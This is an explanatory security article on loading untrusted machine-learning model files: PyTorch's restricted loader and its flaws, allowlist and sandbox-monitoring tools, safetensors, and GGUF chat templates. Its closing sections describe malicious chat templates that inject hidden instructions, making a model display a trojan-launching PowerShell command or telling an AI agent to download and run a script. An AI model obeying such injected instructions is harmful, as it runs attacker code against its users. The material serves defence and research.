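A *restricted loader* checks each import and call in a pickle program against an allowlist before executing it, and stops at the first one that isn't listed. A scanner only reports on a file, so anyone who loads the file afterwards still runs everything in it. Because a restricted loader uses an allowlist, it can block dangerous functions that nobody has recognised as dangerous, but it also rejects harmless models that need an unlisted callable.

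A bug in a restricted loader also matters more than a bug in a scanner. *SafePickle* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious pickle files, points out that a restricted loader, unlike a scanner, has to execute the pickle program, so a gap in its checks can let a payload run immediately.

### PyTorch's `weights_only` option

The main restricted loader for pickle-based models is part of PyTorch, and `torch.load` uses it when the `weights_only` option is on. Kellas and colleagues date the option to PyTorch 1.13, in November 2022. For the next two years, users had to turn it on themselves. PyTorch's developers turned it on by default in test builds in November 2024, and PyTorch (2025) announced version 2.6, the first full release with that default, on 29 January 2025. Keras has a comparable setting, safe mode, for its own format.

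In the PyTorch developer forum post *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki explained the switch and gave a recent example of the danger. An intern at ByteDance had attacked model training on large computer clusters, partly by inserting code into checkpoints.

The source code of PyTorch 2.6.0 contains the allowlist, which later versions may have changed.

| Permitted by default | Examples |
|---|---|
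| Functions that rebuild tensors | `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, `_rebuild_parameter` |
| Types for tensors, their storage and their number formats | `torch.Tensor`, `torch.Size` |
| A few Python types | `OrderedDict`, `Counter`, `set`, `bytearray`, `complex` |
| One text-encoding function, for recreating bytes | `_codecs.encode` |

NumPy's functions are not on the list. A comment in the code explains that PyTorch's developers have no control over them.

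PyTorch's loader has its own version of the pickle machine. Python's version imports whatever module an instruction names, but PyTorch's only looks up the full name in a table of objects already in memory and puts the matching object on the stack. If it finds no match, it stops with an error and does not import the module.

The loader checks again when it runs later opcodes. `REDUCE` can call only permitted functions, and `BUILD` can restore the state only of tensors, parameters, ordered dictionaries and other permitted types. The loader also implements only 34 of pickle's 68 opcodes. It omits the extension opcodes, which are hard for scanners to interpret, so a file that uses one fails to load.

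### Why a Sleepy Pickle file fails to load

If the small file with the added `print` call were saved as a PyTorch checkpoint, loading it would fail at that call's first instruction, `GLOBAL 'builtins print'`, because `print` isn't on the list. The word "loading" would never appear on the screen, and `torch.load` would raise an error instead of returning the dictionary.

A Sleepy Pickle payload needs a similar import. Fickling, for example, inserted a call to `eval` in the 2021 demonstration by Trail of Bits. If an attacker adds such a call to the end of a plain checkpoint of weights, the loader responds as follows:

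1. It rebuilds all the tensors, because the functions this requires are on the list.
2. It reaches the instruction that imports `eval` and finds no match in its table.
3. It stops with an error before the payload can run, and returns no model.

If the file contains a whole model object, the loader stops much earlier, at the name of the model's class. It would stop at the same instruction in a harmless file of the same kind, so the error doesn't show whether the file is malicious. A user who responds by turning the option off will run any payload inside.

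The option also does not protect against weights that an attacker edited before publication, as in the PoisonGPT experiment, because loading them requires only permitted functions.

### Adding a callable to the list

Users can permit more callables with PyTorch's `add_safe_globals`, which permits them until the program ends or clears the list. To permit them only within one block of code, users can call `safe_globals` instead. `get_safe_globals` shows what has been added.

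Adding a class to the allowlist lets the file create an instance of it and set the instance's state through the class's `__setstate__` method, so a reviewer needs to read that method too.

In version 2.6.0, the loader always refuses callables that a file names under four modules (`os`, `sys`, `posix` and `nt`), even if the user tries to add them. The ban doesn't cover `eval` or `exec`. If a user adds either one, any file loaded while the addition is in force can run whatever code it contains.

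Libraries can extend the list too. NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals* describes a function that registers classes from Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, with PyTorch's loader. Two programs with the same version of PyTorch can therefore permit different callables, so it is worth checking what `get_safe_globals` returns before loading a file from a stranger.

### Two flaws in the loader

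OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records that a malicious file could run commands on the victim's computer even when PyTorch loaded it with `weights_only=True`. PyTorch's documentation had described this setting as safe for years. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, and its severity score in the entry is 9.3 out of 10.

In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, a talk at the DEF CON security conference, Zhou and Song (2025) explain how they bypassed PyTorch's `weights_only` option. The option still accepted files in the TorchScript format, and they used several weaknesses in the engine that handles TorchScript to run their own code. Restricting the pickle instructions did not stop the attack because it went through a different part of PyTorch.

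Version 2.6.0 blocked this attack, and the public record appeared 11 weeks later, on 18 April 2025. Even people who had turned the option on in an older version remained exposed until they upgraded.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-24747, was in the restricted pickle machine itself. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), the loader didn't check that the instructions for filling a dictionary were acting on a dictionary, or that the amount of data in the archive matched the amount declared in the file. A malicious file could use these gaps to corrupt the program's memory.

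The first gap is visible in the 2.6.0 source code, where the loader checks that `APPEND` acts on a list but has no equivalent check for `SETITEM`. Python can also assign values to positions in a tensor, so in principle a file could have changed some weights during loading without calling a function.

OSV's *CVE-2026-24747* (27 January 2026) rates the severity at 8.8 and says the memory corruption could lead to code execution. This is weaker evidence than for the TorchScript flaw, whose finders did run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed the memory corruption.

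| PyTorch version | `weights_only` on by default | TorchScript flaw | Memory flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 to 2.5.1 | No | Present | Present |
| 2.6 to 2.9 | Yes | Fixed | Present |
| 2.10 and later | Yes | Fixed | Fixed |

Many computers still have old versions of PyTorch. In June 2026, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* page marked the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One of those packages, version 1.13.1, also predates the stricter default.

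No later flaw in the option appears to be public as of early December 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because the option had existed for more than two years before the TorchScript flaw became public. In October 2025, PyTorch documented the option's limits. A malicious file may still make the program hang or run out of memory, and memory corruption may still be possible. Loading can also return unexpected objects that cause damage later, for example if the user's code builds a *sparse* tensor (one that stores only selected entries) from positions outside its bounds.

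### Misusing a permitted callable

Both flaws let a file do something that the loader was supposed to prevent, and upgrading fixes them. An attacker may also be able to do harm with a permitted function. Upgrading doesn't help then, because the loader is designed to check which functions a file calls, but usually not whether their arguments are sensible.

In the simplified model library of Kellas and colleagues, for instance, the pickle passes a filename to the function that reads the weights, so whoever wrote the pickle chooses which file the program opens. If a list permits this function, an attacker gains some control over the victim's files, even though the function has a legitimate purpose.

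A function that loads another pickle is more dangerous, because the inner pickle may run without restrictions. To avoid this, NVIDIA's Megatron Core uses its own version of a PyTorch function for loading nested data, with `weights_only` turned on.

PyTorch's default list of allowed functions is short, and most of them only assemble tensors, so an attacker has little to misuse. Users are responsible for anything they add to the list. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* treats running an untrusted model as equivalent to running untrusted code, and says the risks it describes under secure use do not count as vulnerabilities in PyTorch.

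### How many honest models the loader refuses

Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. They used Fickling to list the callables in each file and compared them with the callables that PyTorch's loader allows by default. Downloading or analysis failed for 74 repositories. Of the other 1,426, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader would refuse. Those repositories received 79.6 million downloads in a month.

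Only 36 callables caused all these refusals, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's `transformers`. A single careful review of these callables could therefore help many users, although some callables may be too dangerous to allow.

Some libraries avoid refusals by turning the option off. The maintainers of the text-analysis library `flair` did this in its loading function because `flair` models need callables that aren't on the allowed list. Users who follow the library's instructions therefore get an unrestricted load even with the newest version of PyTorch. CERT/CC warns that the training framework PyTorch Lightning also doesn't enforce the option.

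Users can override such libraries by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which turns the option on for every call to `torch.load`. Affected `flair` models will then fail to load, but the user will learn that these models need unlisted callables. The variable doesn't restrict code that calls Python's `pickle` module directly. A similarly named variable, `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, turns the option off wherever the code leaves it unset, so administrators should check that nobody has set this variable.

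### PickleBall: a separate list for each library

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to load more benign models without allowing every callable. It analyses a library's source code to work out which callables a benign model from that library should need. The resulting *policy* lists the callables a file may import and, separately, those it may call as functions.

The user tells PickleBall which class of model to expect, and it builds the policy as follows:

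1. It puts the model's class in a queue.
2. It takes a class from the queue and looks for a `__reduce__` method.
3. If the class has this method, PickleBall adds the function it names to both lists and puts the types of the function's arguments in the queue.
4. If the class doesn't have the method, PickleBall adds the class to the import list only. It then puts the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes in the queue.
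5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the process always ends.

In the simplified library, the class `Model` has one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. `Model` has no `__reduce__` method, so PickleBall adds `Model` to the import list and puts `Tensor` in the queue. `Tensor` has one, which names `read_weights_to_tensor`, so PickleBall adds that function to both lists. The function's argument is a filename, a basic type that needs no rebuilding. A Sleepy Pickle payload that needs `eval` would fail because `eval` is on neither list.

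PickleBall then enforces the policy *lazily*. PyTorch's loader stops as soon as a file names an unlisted callable, whereas PickleBall creates a placeholder and continues. The placeholder only raises a security error if something calls or accesses it, even after loading has finished. A model can therefore load with unlisted objects in it, as long as nothing uses them. For example, 12 `flair` models contained leftover training records of types missing from the policy, but still worked because they didn't need those records to make predictions.

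### What PickleBall loaded and what it refused

The team tested PickleBall on 252 benign models from 16 libraries. They counted a model as loaded only if it also made the same prediction as it did after an unrestricted load.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| `flair` (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
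| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

PyTorch's loader refused every model from four libraries and accepted every model from the other 12. The overall percentages depend heavily on which libraries the sample includes, so the results for a user's own library are a better guide.

Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models. Kellas and colleagues attribute these to inconsistent names. For instance, the policy permits `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, but some files call the same class `models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues attribute the 36 YOLOv11 failures to the models rebuilding some parts with custom or potentially harmful callables, such as `getattr`. Both explanations could be true. Developers could fix a naming mismatch with a list of equivalent names, but `getattr`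 is too easy to misuse to allow.

In the other seven failures, one `flair` model and three PyAnnote models used a leftover training record during loading. Another PyAnnote model needed a class that the library keeps only for old files, and the analysis had missed it. Two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but opened a second pickle file while making a prediction, and that file called a function outside the policy.

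PickleBall stopped all 84 malicious models in the test, and so did PyTorch's loader. PickleBall's advantage was that it loaded 44 more honest models.

Enforcing the policy made the pickle-loading step 2.62% slower on average. That comparison used the Python version of the pickle machine, not the optimised C version, so the slowdown relative to an ordinary load could be larger. Building a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library and has to be repeated only when the library's code changes.

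Using PickleBall on a new library may take some manual work. The researchers had to edit the source code of 5 of the 16 libraries before the analysis worked properly, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each.

### Can a determined attacker get around the list?

Trail of Bits wrote in 2021 that attackers could "almost always" get around restricted loaders. In a 2024 article, the firm dismissed them as ineffective but described no specific bypass. Zhou and Song later proved the firm right about the PyTorch of that time, when the TorchScript flaw was still unpatched.

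Kellas and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues, who studied restricted loaders that developers wrote for other kinds of software and found ways around their allowlists. Some loaders follow chains of attributes, so a file can start from a permitted object and reach a dangerous one. PyTorch's loader and PickleBall prevent this. Against loaders that do, Huang and colleagues' method amounts to searching the allowlist by hand for something an attacker could use.

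The 84 blocked models don't settle the dispute, because they contain functions such as `eval` that a model library has no reason to permit. As far as the paper describes, nobody designed them to get past a restricted loader. A dedicated attacker would instead look for harmful combinations of permitted callables. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on either loader but leave open whether one is possible.

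PickleBall gives that attacker more options. Its policy for `sentence_transformers`, a popular text library, permits 1,087 imports and calls to 61 functions, although the models in the test needed only five imports and two functions. The separate call list makes the long import list less dangerous, but the policy is still much broader than necessary.

Trail of Bits' judgement of "ineffective" is therefore too strong for PyTorch 2.10 or later with the default list. An attacker would need a new flaw or a harmful use of a few tensor functions, which is much harder to find than a dangerous function missing from a scanner's denylist. The judgement is more convincing for old versions and for lists that users have extended without reading the code. Both loaders assume that the installed libraries are genuine, so they offer no protection if an attacker has replaced a trusted module.

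### What to do when the loader refuses a file

The first suggestion in PyTorch's error message is to load the file again with `weights_only=False`, if the user trusts its source. This is the quickest fix, but it runs everything in the file. A safer procedure is:

1. **Look for another file.** The publisher may offer a safetensors version or a checkpoint that contains only weights. Some fine-tuned models come with a small extra pickle of training settings, which users don't normally need in order to run the model.
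2. **List all the refused callables.** The error message names only the first one. `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` lists most of the others.
3. **Ask the right person to check them.** This should be someone who can read the library's code and isn't in a hurry to use the model. In an organisation, one person or team should maintain the list for everyone. Individuals who can't read the code can ask the library's maintainers. The model's publisher is not a suitable judge, because a malicious publisher would say that the file is safe.
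4. **Read the installed code.** For a function, the reviewer should follow the other functions it calls. For a class, the reviewer should read `__new__` and `__setstate__`. Code that evaluates text, fetches attributes by name, opens files or network connections, or loads another pickle needs particular attention.
5. **Permit the callable for one load only.** `safe_globals` does this. The reviewer should record the library's version and check the callable again after an update.

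The decision depends on what the refused callable does and where it comes from.

| Refused callable | Decision |
|---|---|
| A NumPy number type | Permit it for this load after confirming that it comes from the genuine NumPy package |
| A class from the library that the model is supposed to use | Permit it only after reading its code |
| A callable from a package that the model has no clear reason to use | Do not load the file |
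| `eval`, `exec`, `getattr`, or a function that runs commands or loads unrestricted pickles | Do not permit it |

It also makes sense to give up when there is too much code to check. The YOLOv11 models in PickleBall's test used 63 different callables between them, and reviewing all 63 properly could take longer than finding another model. The user can instead ask the publisher to save the weights separately. The restricted loader would then accept the file without allowing any more callables.

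## Loading a suspect file in a watched sandbox

If a restricted loader refuses a file and the publisher has no safer version, the user can find out what the file does by loading it on an isolated computer. Isolation limits the harm a payload can do, and a monitor records what the program does while the model loads and runs.

### Preparing the machine and running the file

1. **Create a disposable virtual machine.** A container is lighter but shares the host's operating-system kernel, so a payload that breaks out of it reaches the host more easily. Deleting the machine afterwards removes anything the payload left behind, such as a scheduled task, a new login key or an altered copy of PyTorch.
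2. **Install the software the model needs.** Use the same versions as in production, and get packages from their usual source, not from links on the model's page. A payload that can't find a package it needs will fail, and the test will miss it.
3. **Keep real credentials off the machine.** It should have no passwords, access keys, browser profiles or shared folders, so the payload has nothing to steal. Fake keys in the usual places are useful bait, because loading a model gives a program no reason to open them.
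4. **Block outbound connections.** This stops reverse shells, uploads of stolen data and downloads of further malware. The block should cover internal addresses too, since cloud providers often hand out credentials through one.
5. **Limit privileges and resources.** An ordinary user account prevents the payload from changing system files or loading code into the kernel, unless it exploits a flaw. Limits on processor time, memory and new processes stop it from mining cryptocurrency or freezing the machine.
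6. **Start the monitor and load the file as production would.** If production needs PyTorch's restriction turned off, the test needs it off too.
7. **Give the model an input.** Some files return an object whose payload runs only when the program calls it.
8. **Copy out the log and delete the machine.** A pickle file saved during the test should stay behind, because of the self-copying payload that Trail of Bits demonstrated.

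Step 7 matters because a test that stops after loading would miss many payloads. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face and recorded 22 payloads as running during loading and 19 during execution. The second number is somewhat too high, because it includes the reverse shell described earlier, whose command ran while the file was loading.

Blocking the network protects the user but can also hide evidence. A payload that can't reach its server may stop before doing anything else, so the user should treat any unexplained attempt to connect as a warning, even if it fails.

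### How ModelShield traces an action back to the model

A program must make a *system call* to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. A payload still needs these calls if an attacker changes the function name in the pickle file, so a monitor in the kernel can detect one that a scanner's denylist would miss.

Ordinary loading also makes system calls. A single call to `torch.load` can produce thousands, from PyTorch itself, graphics-card software and other packages, so ModelShield has to work out which ones belong to the model.

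ModelShield first identifies the file's format and creates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model or a sequence of tokens for a language model. It then replaces the loading functions of 17 machine-learning frameworks with *wrappers*, which do some extra work and call the original function. Just before `torch.load` runs, its wrapper writes a label into a kernel table. The label identifies the model and shows whether the program is loading or running it. After loading, ModelShield also wraps the functions of the model object.

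Small programs that run in the Linux kernel through a feature called eBPF record each system call and look up the label of the thread that made it. When a labelled thread starts another thread or process, the programs copy its label to the new one. In the reverse-shell case, ModelShield connected all the activity across four processes to one model load.

The last stage compares the labelled calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, each an ordered sequence of actions. One pattern for stealing a login key has four steps:

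1. Open a known credential file for reading.
2. Read from that file.
3. Connect to an outside address.
4. Send data through that connection.

Flagging a program by the order of its steps alone would cause false alarms, because a harmless program might read a system file to look up a network address and then connect to a server to download weights. ModelShield therefore requires related steps to share a file, a connection or a similar amount of data. It allows for the increase in size when a program encodes data as Base64 text before sending it, which turns a 3,000-byte key into about 4,000 bytes.

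The 195 patterns are still a denylist, but they list behaviours instead of function names. To look for gaps, Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5 the system calls of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed. GPT-5.5 found a file that ran an operating-system command, and they added a pattern for it. It also confidently reported a harmless model as malicious, so a person reviews each proposed pattern.

### Accuracy on known files

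Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the 252 benign and 84 malicious files from the PickleBall collection. It flagged none of the benign files and 47 of the malicious ones. They examined the other 37 individually:

| Why ModelShield did not flag the file | Files |
|---|---|
| The payload ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing text | 23 |
| The payload needed a package that was not installed | 5 |
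| The payload was for Windows, and the test ran on Linux | 4 |
| The payload contained an error or needed a missing file | 4 |
| The file had no payload | 1 |

ModelShield's detection rate is therefore 56% by the original labels, but 28 of the misses were files that could not have done harm as supplied. That leaves 56 files with a working, harmful payload, of which ModelShield caught 47 (84%). After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, it caught 52 (93%). The remaining four need a Windows machine.

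The tool raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 252 files are too few to show how it would perform on a hub. Its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, scanning 10,000 models, of which only 8 are malicious, would produce around 120 false alarms.

ModelShield also caught all 29 published evasion variants in a second test. These were the 15 function cases and ten packaging methods from the scanner tests, plus four attacks that misused TensorFlow's own operators. Ali and Case put the same kind of payload, which accesses a private login key, in the first 25 files. The test is therefore good evidence that disguising how a file reaches a harmful action doesn't fool ModelShield, but little evidence of how well it catches payloads whose actions are hard to see.

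The median scan took 12.3 seconds, excluding download time, and 90% of scans finished within 35.5 seconds. This is about five times as long as ModelScan or ModelAudit takes, but one copy of the scanner could still check nearly 4,900 models a day. Ali and Case limited each file to 5 GB, which would exclude the 6.43 GB GPT-2 XL file that a Sleepy Pickle attacker might alter.

### Other ways to judge system calls

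Three other research tools also run the model and watch its system calls, but they use different rules to decide what is suspicious.

ModelTracer, from Casey and colleagues' study, raises an alarm if a model performs one of a few sensitive operations while loading. According to Ali and Case, 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms, because it lacked the context to tell harmful uses of a system call from ordinary ones. For example, importing a common Hugging Face package can open a network socket before the model has done anything.

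*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes DynaHug, a tool that learns what normal loading looks like. It loads popular models for one task, such as text generation, in a container and counts how often each system call occurs. A classifier trained on those counts then flags any model that differs too much from the popular ones.

*RE-MOAT* (Digregorio et al., 2026) uses an allowlist, based on the observation that models in the same framework interact with the computer in very similar ways. Digregorio and colleagues ran about 1,600 ordinary models and recorded which actions PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow needed when loading or running them. After manual review, each list had 4 to 21 entries. RE-MOAT reports any action outside the list, such as connecting to a server while loading a local file. It imports the libraries and prepares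 the hardware before it begins monitoring, to avoid false alarms from the framework's own start-up.

The table compares results on the PickleBall files. Digregorio and colleagues left out three Windows payloads and treated the file without a payload as benign, so their totals differ slightly.

| Tool | Rule for raising an alarm | Malicious files flagged | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | A sensitive operation occurs | 42 of 80 | 1 of 254 |
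| DynaHug | The counts of system calls are unusual | 84 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| RE-MOAT | An action is not on the allowlist | 59 of 80 | 0 of 254 |
| ModelShield | A sequence matches a harmful pattern | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

ModelTracer raised one false alarm on 254 benign files, which is consistent with the figure of 84%. At a 0.4% false alarm rate, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false if 8 in 10,000 models are malicious.

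DynaHug did far better in its designers' own test on text-generation models, where it caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious files and wrongly flagged only one of 2,025 benign ones. Ali and Case used the version trained on text-generation models, but the PickleBall files come from many kinds of model. The designers' test was also easier than a search for new attacks, because they made most of its malicious files by inserting payloads into ordinary models. Nambiar and colleagues note that system calls vary with the computer and its software, so a user would probably have to train DynaHug separately for each task and on the machine that runs the tests.

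RE-MOAT has the best evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Digregorio and colleagues used it to monitor 77,974 model files from Hugging Face as they loaded. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. This suggests a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 26,000. They did not check the unflagged files for attacks, so the scan doesn't show how many it missed. They also excluded 10,815 files that needed packages they had not installed.

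The 21 payloads that RE-MOAT missed in the table did no harm to the computer, and most just printed a message. In a separate test, it detected all 31 working demonstrations of attacks on the three frameworks, including one that abused a Keras feature in a way not yet public.

### Why a weight swap can pass unnoticed

The papers on ModelShield, DynaHug and RE-MOAT do not test a payload that only changes a model's weights, so it is an inference from how these tools work that they could miss one.

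In the small example file, a payload changes *c* from 1 to 3 after the pickle machine has rebuilt the weights. The program has already read the new value as part of the file, so Python can overwrite the old one in memory without opening another file, connecting to a network or starting a program. The system calls can therefore be the same as those for the genuine file.

A ROME patch for GPT-2 XL takes more computation, because the payload must multiply two vectors into a 41 MB matrix and add it to the original weights. Python may make system calls to get memory for the result, but loading a 6.43 GB model makes many such calls anyway. Digregorio and colleagues observed that matrix operations do not generate system calls when they measured RE-MOAT's speed. Their threat model also excludes attacks on a model's predictions, so by their definition RE-MOAT would not be wrong to pass a file that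 swaps weights.

ModelShield would probably pass it too, because its patterns don't cover changes to weights. DynaHug is harder to predict because it counts calls that request memory and coordinate threads, and a large calculation could raise those counts. DynaHug would detect the increase only if it stood out from the normal variation between models, and a small edit might not change the counts at all.

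Hooks pose the same problem, since they also change only what is in memory. Even if a hook put stolen text in an answer, a monitor on a serving machine would record only the program sending an answer to a user, as usual.

A sandbox may still catch a weight swap through the payload's other actions. The payload might read an extra file to find out where it is running, import an unusual package or download the patch from a server. RE-MOAT would report any of these actions that fell outside the allowlist. But an attacker can put the whole patch in the pickle file, as the Trail of Bits demonstration did.

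### Payloads that wait

All four tools can detect only what happens during the test, so they can miss a payload that runs only under certain conditions. The precautions needed depend on those conditions.

A payload may wait for a certain date or a set delay before it runs. To check for a date trigger, the user can run the test several times with the machine's clock set to different dates, including the planned date of deployment. This will miss a payload set for a date the user didn't try. A payload can also wait longer than the test lasts, and ModelShield stops after 300 seconds.

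A payload may run only in a particular place or organisation. The one in the GPT-2 XL demonstration checked the time zone. A sandbox should therefore have the same time zone, language and style of hostname as the production machines, but it should not reuse their credentials or give the payload any other real secrets or access.

Random test inputs are very unlikely to contain a secret trigger. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an input of 100 random tokens has about a 0.2% chance of containing a particular token and about a 1 in 25 million chance of containing a particular sequence of two tokens. Inputs from the user's real work are a better test, but an attacker can choose a phrase that ordinary users would never type.

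Some malware checks whether it is running in a virtual machine and does nothing if so. Nambiar and colleagues tested DynaHug on one payload that did this, one that was delayed, one that arrived in stages and one with disguised code. DynaHug detected all four because they still made unusual system calls. The virtual-machine check itself required extra file reads. Four examples built on the same package are limited evidence, and the researchers assume in general that the attacker does not try to interfere with monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues say that RE-MOAT has no defences against such evasion, although they know of no public model that uses it.

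Whether a payload can detect that it is being monitored depends partly on the monitor. DynaHug and RE-MOAT use a standard debugging facility that a program can detect. According to Ali and Case, the monitored program can't detect ModelShield's eBPF programs. However, ModelShield's wrappers are in the same Python process as the payload, which could in principle detect them.

A payload can also do nothing by accident. Nine of the 56 working payloads in the PickleBall test did nothing because they needed Windows or a missing package, not because their makers had tried to evade ModelShield. A test that stops with an error is therefore incomplete, even if the monitor reports nothing suspicious.

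In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, ModelShield missed three of the eight malicious ones. Two of the three crashed the framework before their payloads ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further. If the user accepts every model that raises no alarm, the chance that an accepted model is malicious falls from 1 in 1,250 to about 1 in 3,300. Also rejecting models that crash would lower it to about 1 in 10,000. Both estimates rest on only eight malicious models, and they cover attacks on the computer, not weight swaps. A clean run gives almost no evidence about whether a model's weights were swapped.

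## Using file formats that are meant not to run code

Users have much less need for scanners, restricted loaders and sandboxes if they choose a format that stores only data, such as safetensors, instead of one that may contain instructions. GGUF files also store weights as plain data, but they usually contain a small program that prepares the model's input. Some JSON-based formats look like data but let the file specify which Python functions the loader calls.

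### How a safetensors file works

Hugging Face designed safetensors to replace pickle for storing weights and handed it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026, according to PyTorch. In the project's documentation, Hugging Face describes a file with three parts:

1. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position.
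3. The rest of the file is the tensors' raw bytes, with no gaps between them.

Suppose a developer saves the weights of *y = xa + c*, with *a* = 2 and *c* = 1, as two tensors of one 32-bit number each. The header is:

```
{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[0,4]},"c":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[1],"data_offsets":[4,8]}}
```

`F32` means 32-bit numbers, and `data_offsets` gives the start and end of each tensor, counted from the first byte after the header. The header text is 107 bytes long, and five trailing spaces, which the format allows, bring it to 112 bytes.

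| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | The number 112 |
| 8–119 | The header and its five spaces |
| 120–123 | 2.0, the value of *a* |
| 124–127 | 1.0, the value of *c* |

The loader goes through the file in order:

1. It reads the header's length and stops if this is more than 100 MB.
2. It reads the header and checks that it starts with `{` and is valid JSON.
3. It checks that each tensor starts where the previous one ended, and that its length fits its shape and number type. In the example, each tensor must take up exactly 4 bytes.
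4. It checks that the last tensor ends at the end of the file.
5. It gives the program each tensor's name, shape and numbers.

None of these steps looks up or calls a function that the file names. An attacker could name a tensor `builtins print`, but the loader would use those words only as a label. In the pickle example, the same words after a `GLOBAL` opcode made Python fetch the `print` function.

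### The 2023 audit of safetensors

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI commissioned Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports ten findings from two person-weeks of work, with three rated medium severity and none rated high. None allowed a safetensors file to run code when a program loaded it.

The most notable finding was that the library ignored any data after the last tensor. An attacker could append a Keras model to a safetensors file, and two programs could load different models from the same file. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors made the PDF of their report also a valid ZIP archive containing four example files. Hugging Face responded by adding the check in step 4.

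Another finding was that two programs could read different weights from the same file if its header lists a tensor name twice. Hugging Face's library rejects such a file, but Python's standard JSON parser keeps the second entry, and a popular parser for the Go language keeps the first. Hugging Face improved the format's documentation, but that can't fix other people's programs.

Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings by late April 2023. It left the tenth, about empty tensors, unresolved because PyTorch produces them and the library has to accept them. The title of the sponsors' announcement, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, is more confident than its text, where the sponsors acknowledge that no audit can prove the absence of flaws.

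Two person-weeks of review in 2023 are modest evidence that today's library is safe. The format's simple layout is a better reason for confidence because it gives an attacker little to exploit. But a program with its own loading code can still contain ordinary bugs. Crucible, a security research project, lists three flaws in the model-loading code of stable-diffusion.cpp, an image generator. The image generator's maintainer has since fixed them by hardening the code that reads safetensors and GGUF files.

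### GGUF and its chat templates

People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF files with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio or Ollama. A GGUF file starts with a header and a table of metadata, followed by a list of tensors, some padding and the weights.

The metadata in a GGUF file usually include a *chat template*, a short program in a language called Jinja2. Before each reply, the software runs the template to turn the conversation into the text the model receives, for example by adding a marker before each speaker's words. GGUF files can therefore contain code, although Jinja2 is much more limited than Python.

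*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that programs written in C++ run templates in a restricted engine without Python, where the usual tricks for reaching the operating system from a template don't work. But a malicious template can still add instructions to the model's input that never appear in the chat window, an attack that Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* described in July 2025.

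Switching to safetensors does not remove the risk, because safetensors models usually have the same kind of template in a separate file, such as `tokenizer_config.json`.

Templates are short enough to read. A condition that checks for a particular phrase in the user's message is suspicious, as is text that has nothing to do with formatting. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* estimates that Hugging Face hosted over 180,000 compressed models in January 2026, of which only around 2,600 had distinct templates. Most templates should therefore be easy to compare with the original publisher's. The user should read the template in the downloaded file, since an attacker can make the repository display a clean one online.

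### What ran in the November 2026 trojan case

The search of Hugging Face mentioned earlier was Düzgün's scan of 26 November 2026. The five malicious repositories it found all contained GGUF files and came from two accounts.

The first account, Mir2k, published two models with a complete Windows trojan after the last tensor. Programs that load GGUF files never read that part, so the models worked normally. Safetensors files could also hide data this way until the 2023 audit. Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line.

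| What the user does | What happens | Does the trojan run? |
|---|---|---|
| Loads the model | The software reads the weights and skips the trojan | No |
| Sends a message | The template adds a hidden instruction, and the model displays the command | No |
| Pastes the command into PowerShell | The command extracts the trojan from the model file and starts it | Yes |

The second account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack succeeded only if the model obeyed and the user had allowed the agent to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

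Loading these files therefore did not run the trojan or the script. Once it was running, the trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take webcam pictures, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

The number of victims is also unknown. Düzgün counted 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories. Both figures count downloads, not people, despite the title of Düzgün's article. Some downloads from Mir2k came before 26 November and included the trojan but not the template that triggered it.

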